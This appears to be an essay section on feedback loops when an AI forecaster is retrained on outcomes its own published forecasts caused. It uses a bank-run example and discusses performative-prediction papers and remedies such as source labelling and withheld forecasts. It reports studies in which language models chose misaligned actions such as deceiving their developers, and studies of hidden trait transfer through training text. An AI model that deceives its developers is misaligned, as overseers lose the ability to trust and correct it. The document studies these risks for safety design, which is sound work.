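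In Remark 3.31, Bengio and colleagues allow published answers to return as training data, provided that the effects of version one's answers don't influence the run that produced version one. If those effects are observed later, a later run may include them in a larger data set, but only as ordinary labelled observations. Version one therefore gains nothing in training by manipulating future data.

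This addresses the worry that a version might plan on behalf of its successors, but it doesn't settle what the successors learn. The design forbids a version's answers from causing its own training data but allows them to cause the next version's. Version one's forecasts are in version two's past, and the shuffles that define consequence-invariance leave the past unchanged. They therefore don't change a bank run that version one caused, and version two has to explain the run like any other event.

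### Retraining the bank forecaster

Suppose a simple forecaster learns the recent failure rate of banks and publishes it as its forecast for similar banks. Each new version trains on what happened to the banks in the previous version's forecasts. The table shows two series of versions that differ only in their first forecast.

| Version | Forecast, first series | Banks that fail | Forecast, second series | Banks that fail |
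|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 30% | 0.60 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 30% | 0.95 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 30% | 0.95 | 95% |

The first version might start at 0.20 if its records came from ordinary years, and at 0.60 if they came from a banking crisis. In the series that starts at 0.60, the forecasts keep causing banks to fail long after the crisis ends, and they match the outcomes from version two onwards. The starting records determine which result occurs, without anyone choosing it. The series that starts at 0.20 follows the same path as Heitzig's search from the baseline to a self-consistent answer, but an oracle only has to work through each step of that search hypothetically, whereas here each step takes a year and affects real banks.

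Retraining, like training with a stop-gradient, doesn't reward predictable outcomes, but when data are scarce, chance can still move forecasts toward the more predictable outcome. Suppose each version learns from only ten banks. When the true rate is 0.30, there is a 15% chance that five or more of the ten fail. The next version then publishes a forecast of at least 0.5, which starts a run on every bank. When the true rate is 0.95, the chance that fewer than five fail is about three in a million. After ten retrainings, there is an 80% chance that a series that began at 0.30 has switched to alarming forecasts, and it will almost certainly stay there. With 100 banks per version, the chance of switching at any one retraining falls to about 1 in 45,000.

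The 2026 rule helps here because the larger data set includes the old records. Suppose a fault makes version one publish 0.60 for 1,000 banks, and 950 of them fail. If the data set also holds 9,000 older records with a failure rate of 20%, the overall rate is 0.275, so version two returns to mild forecasts. The old records are a drawback if they came from the crisis. Suppose there are 1,000 of them with a failure rate of 60%, and each release adds 1,000 more banks, 95% of which fail even though the forecast is lower. The forecast rises from 0.60 to 0.78 and then 0.83, and needs 34 retrainings to come within a percentage point of 0.95.

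Bengio and colleagues do not analyze deliberate attempts to build a data set that steers events, and they think such data is very unlikely to arise by accident. Retraining makes a mild form of this accident more likely. The second series fills its own data set with records of bank runs, and an accurate summary of those records leads to more bank runs.

### When retraining converges

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, together with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, analysed this kind of loop in 2020. They call it repeated risk minimization and write it as

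θₜ₊₁ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ).

Here θₜ is the model at step t, D(θₜ) is the distribution of the records Z that appear after its release, and ℓ is the loss. The next model is the one with the lowest loss on those records. A model is "performatively stable" if retraining on the records it produces returns the same model.

"Performative Prediction" (Perdomo et al., 2020) proves that retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point if ε < γ/β. Here ε is the most that the records can shift per unit of change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. For a single probability scored by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that raising the forecast by ten percentage points must always change the failure rate by less than ten points. For example, suppose the failure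 rate is 0.2 + 0.5p after a forecast of p. A series of forecasts starting at 0.20 would continue with 0.30, 0.35 and 0.375, and one starting at 0.90 would continue with 0.65 and 0.525. Both would approach 0.40.

The bank breaks this condition because its failure rate jumps by 65 percentage points at a forecast of 0.5. The original bank therefore has two stable forecasts instead of one. The reversed bank, where the central bank steps in only after an alarming forecast, has no stable forecast. Retraining on its latest records alternates between 0.95 and 0.30 forever. The 2020 paper includes a similar example and shows that retraining can fail to converge if any one of its assumptions is missing.

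Jumps like this are common wherever people act on a threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. The actual chance of graduating jumps at the cut-off.

Farina and Perdomo also study retraining on the whole accumulated history, which is closer to the 2026 rule. They prove that if the developer picks at random among all the versions so far, the mixture becomes stable however people react, provided the loss is suitably curved. Stable here means that no single fixed model would have done noticeably better on the records the mixture produced. For the reversed bank, a series starting at 0.20 goes to 0.95, 0.63, 0.52 and 0.46, and then settles around 0.5, which gives the same mixture as Perdomo's randomised forecasts.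 The result also covers several companies whose forecasts affect one another's data.

A stable forecast isn't necessarily accurate. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which retraining converges to the only stable model, even though that model has the highest expected loss of any model once its own effects are counted. This confirms that retraining doesn't search for ways to reduce loss by influencing events, but it doesn't avoid harmful influence either.

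### Recording which forecast was public

The simple forecaster goes wrong partly because, like the earlier model with no forecasts in it, it pools banks that had no public forecast with those that had a mild or an alarming one. If each record includes the forecast that was public at the time, the predictor can learn a separate failure rate for each of the three groups. The scaffold can then get a prediction of what would follow each possible forecast, and choose 0.30 under its written rule even if the previous version always published 0.95. The first version's forecast then no longer determines the rest of the series. The 2026 design can hold this information because each version's released answers have their own variables. But its labelling rules require only a source, a venue and a date for each claim, so developers would have to choose to add the public forecasts.

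An AI's past forecasts can be better evidence than a human's. In the hidden-loans example, the human forecasters had seen accounts that the records left out, so nobody could separate the effect of an alarm from the reason for it. A scaffold can store everything an AI predictor received. If later versions have those inputs, they can compare banks that looked the same to the earlier version.

A difficulty remains because banks that looked the same will usually have received the same forecast. The first series never published an alarming forecast, so its records don't show that one would cause a run. The second never published a mild one, so a scaffold designed to pick the less harmful answer has no direct evidence that 0.30 would come true. More retraining on the system's own forecasts won't supply the rate of runs after the forecast that each series never published.

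### Keeping the versions whose forecasts came true

Developers also decide which versions to continue. Suppose two companies each run a forecaster, and one publishes 0.30 for every such bank while the other publishes 0.95. The alarming forecaster has the lower expected loss. After ten banks, a customer who weighted the companies by the probability each had assigned to the outcomes would typically favour the alarming one by about 60 to 1. If customers then pay that company and developers copy its forecaster, the next generation will descend from the forecaster that ruins banks. This can happen without either system being designed to seek it, just as copying the best-scoring learners rewarded influence in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

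It is unclear whether the 2026 rules cover this. In their introduction, Bengio and colleagues exclude any loop in which "deployment outcomes shape the selection of future Predictors". But Requirement 3.36 covers only choices within a training process. It doesn't mention a company's decision about which design to fund, and it couldn't bind customers or investors.

The requirement forbids selecting a predictor "because of" its consequences, so developers may not keep a checkpoint because its published forecasts came true. They might still get around this rule without noticing, by adding those outcomes to the next data set and then preferring whichever design fits it best. An old checkpoint judged this way gets credit for predicting bank runs that its own forecasts caused. An auditor who saw only the measure of fit might not recognise the violation.

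Developers can avoid this by comparing candidates on the same events. For a bank that received a public forecast of 0.95, they can have every candidate estimate the probability of failure given that forecast. A good candidate should estimate 0.95 whether or not it would have published that forecast itself, so the system that started the run has no advantage. This fixes the developers' own tests, but customers will probably still look at the public record.

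### What models absorb from text about AI and by AI

Version two's training data will also include what people wrote about version one, and much that version one wrote. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how text about AI affects language models. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the AI-related text. One model was trained on a normal mixture of web text, and another on the same mixture with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on the normal mixture plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

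The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers. They had written synthetic documents for the scenarios drawn from articles but not for those drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any further training.

| Training text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
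|---|---|---|
| Normal mixture | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the fall to 9% is much stronger evidence than the rise to 51%. The benefit also lasted after the researchers trained all the models to be safe and helpful assistants. When given a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model with the well-behaved examples then chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the normal mixture. The model with the badly behaved examples also ended up better than the one with the normal mixture, so the harm didn't last.

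These models learned from their training text how an AI was likely to behave, then behaved that way. A Scientist AI is supposed to estimate probabilities instead of playing a character, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But press reports about version one's gloomy forecasts could still lead version two to predict that forecasts will be gloomy, as in Maxwell's example.

Text written by a model can pass on the model's traits to another model trained on it, even when the text is about something else. In a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a "teacher" model instructed to love cats wrote number sequences, and a "student" model trained on them sometimes came to prefer cats. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) found the same effect with ordinary sentences, using a teacher with a strong preference for one animal to paraphrase other text. Training on the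 paraphrases raised the student's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the sentences expressed dislike of it. Reading the training text for suspicious content wouldn't have revealed the problem.

The effect may be fragile, however. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traced it to LoRA, a form of training that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. The researchers repeated the number experiment with several animals, using 10,000 examples each time. With a medium-sized set of added weights, one student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% afterwards. The figure after training was 22% with a much larger set, and 12.9% when the researchers removed an introductory prompt that the student had seen throughout training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the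 original weights instead of adding new ones.

The Scientist AI's predictor would start from random weights and train all of them, so this route seems unlikely. But Nief and colleagues tested fine-tuning finished models, not training from scratch on data partly written by an earlier version.

### Labelling who said what

The Scientist AI's main protection against misleading text is to record each claim as something a person wrote, rather than as a fact. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with statements that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on it would start to repeat the statement, and each further copy would make the problem worse. If the data instead records that a certain person wrote on a certain date that the Earth is flat, the predictor learns more from each copy about the people who write such things.

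The same method should stop version one's forecasts from gaining authority through repetition. Suppose ten newspapers report its alarming forecast, and a predictor doubles its odds that the bank will fail for each independent expert warning. If it treated the reports as ten independent warnings, it would raise the probability of failure from 0.20 to 0.996. If it traced them all to a single source, it would raise the probability to 0.33. Even that increase is too large if version two also has all the records version one used, because the forecast then contains no new information about the bank's accounts and matters only for its effect on depositors.

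Source labels can't remove a forecast's influence from records of real events. If version one's forecast ruined the bank, "the bank failed" is a fact, and correctly labelling the source of that statement doesn't reveal that the forecast was the cause. The labels also depend on knowing the source, and an article under a journalist's name may contain paragraphs that an AI wrote.

Bengio and colleagues set out what the labelling must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm. They expect the labelling to offer partial protection against planted data. Fornasiere and colleagues likewise argue their flat-Earth case without running an experiment. A useful test would be to repeat the experiments in *Alignment Pretraining* with the synthetic documents labelled by source and see whether they still change the model's behaviour.

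### Choosing what the next version may learn from

Developers could limit the loop in at least four ways.

| Remedy | What version two can learn about the bank | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use only records from before the first release | It fails with probability 0.20 without a forecast | The records grow out of date |
| Exclude records that forecasts affected | The same, if the exclusions don't bias the sample | Somebody has to identify the affected records |
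| Label sources and public forecasts | What followed each forecast that earlier versions published | Nothing about forecasts they never published |
| Withhold some forecasts at random | What happens with and without the usual forecast | Some users get no answer |

A cut-off date breaks the loop completely, but it also prevents the system from learning how people react to it. The cut-off needn't apply to every subject. Measurements of comets and molecules don't depend on what an AI has predicted about them, so developers could keep adding those after they stop adding records on banks.

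Excluding affected records can mislead, although it sounds more precise. Suppose version one has access to the confidential accounts of 1,000 banks and publishes only its alarming forecasts, which go to 90 of the 100 banks with hidden bad loans and 18 of the 900 sound ones. Removing those 108 banks from the data set removes most of the banks with bad loans. The failure rate among the remaining banks is 0.16, whereas the rate across all 1,000 would have been 0.20 without any forecasts. Exclusion also discards a lot of data. Tice and colleagues' filter for AI-related text flagged 9.3% of their main training data, and removing the flagged text helped less than adding good examples.

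Labels and random withholding work best together. Labels show which forecast each bank received, and withholding ensures that similar banks were sometimes treated differently for a reason unrelated to their accounts. Withholding also lets developers compare versions fairly, on banks that none of the forecasts could have influenced. But as with the counterfactual oracle, measuring a failure rate precisely takes hundreds of withheld forecasts.

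Detecting a serious problem takes far fewer withheld forecasts. In the series that always publishes 0.95, the public record looks excellent because about 95% of the banks fail. If the operators withhold ten forecasts at random and depositors don't notice the gaps, about two of those ten banks will fail, and the chance that eight or more do is less than one in 10,000.
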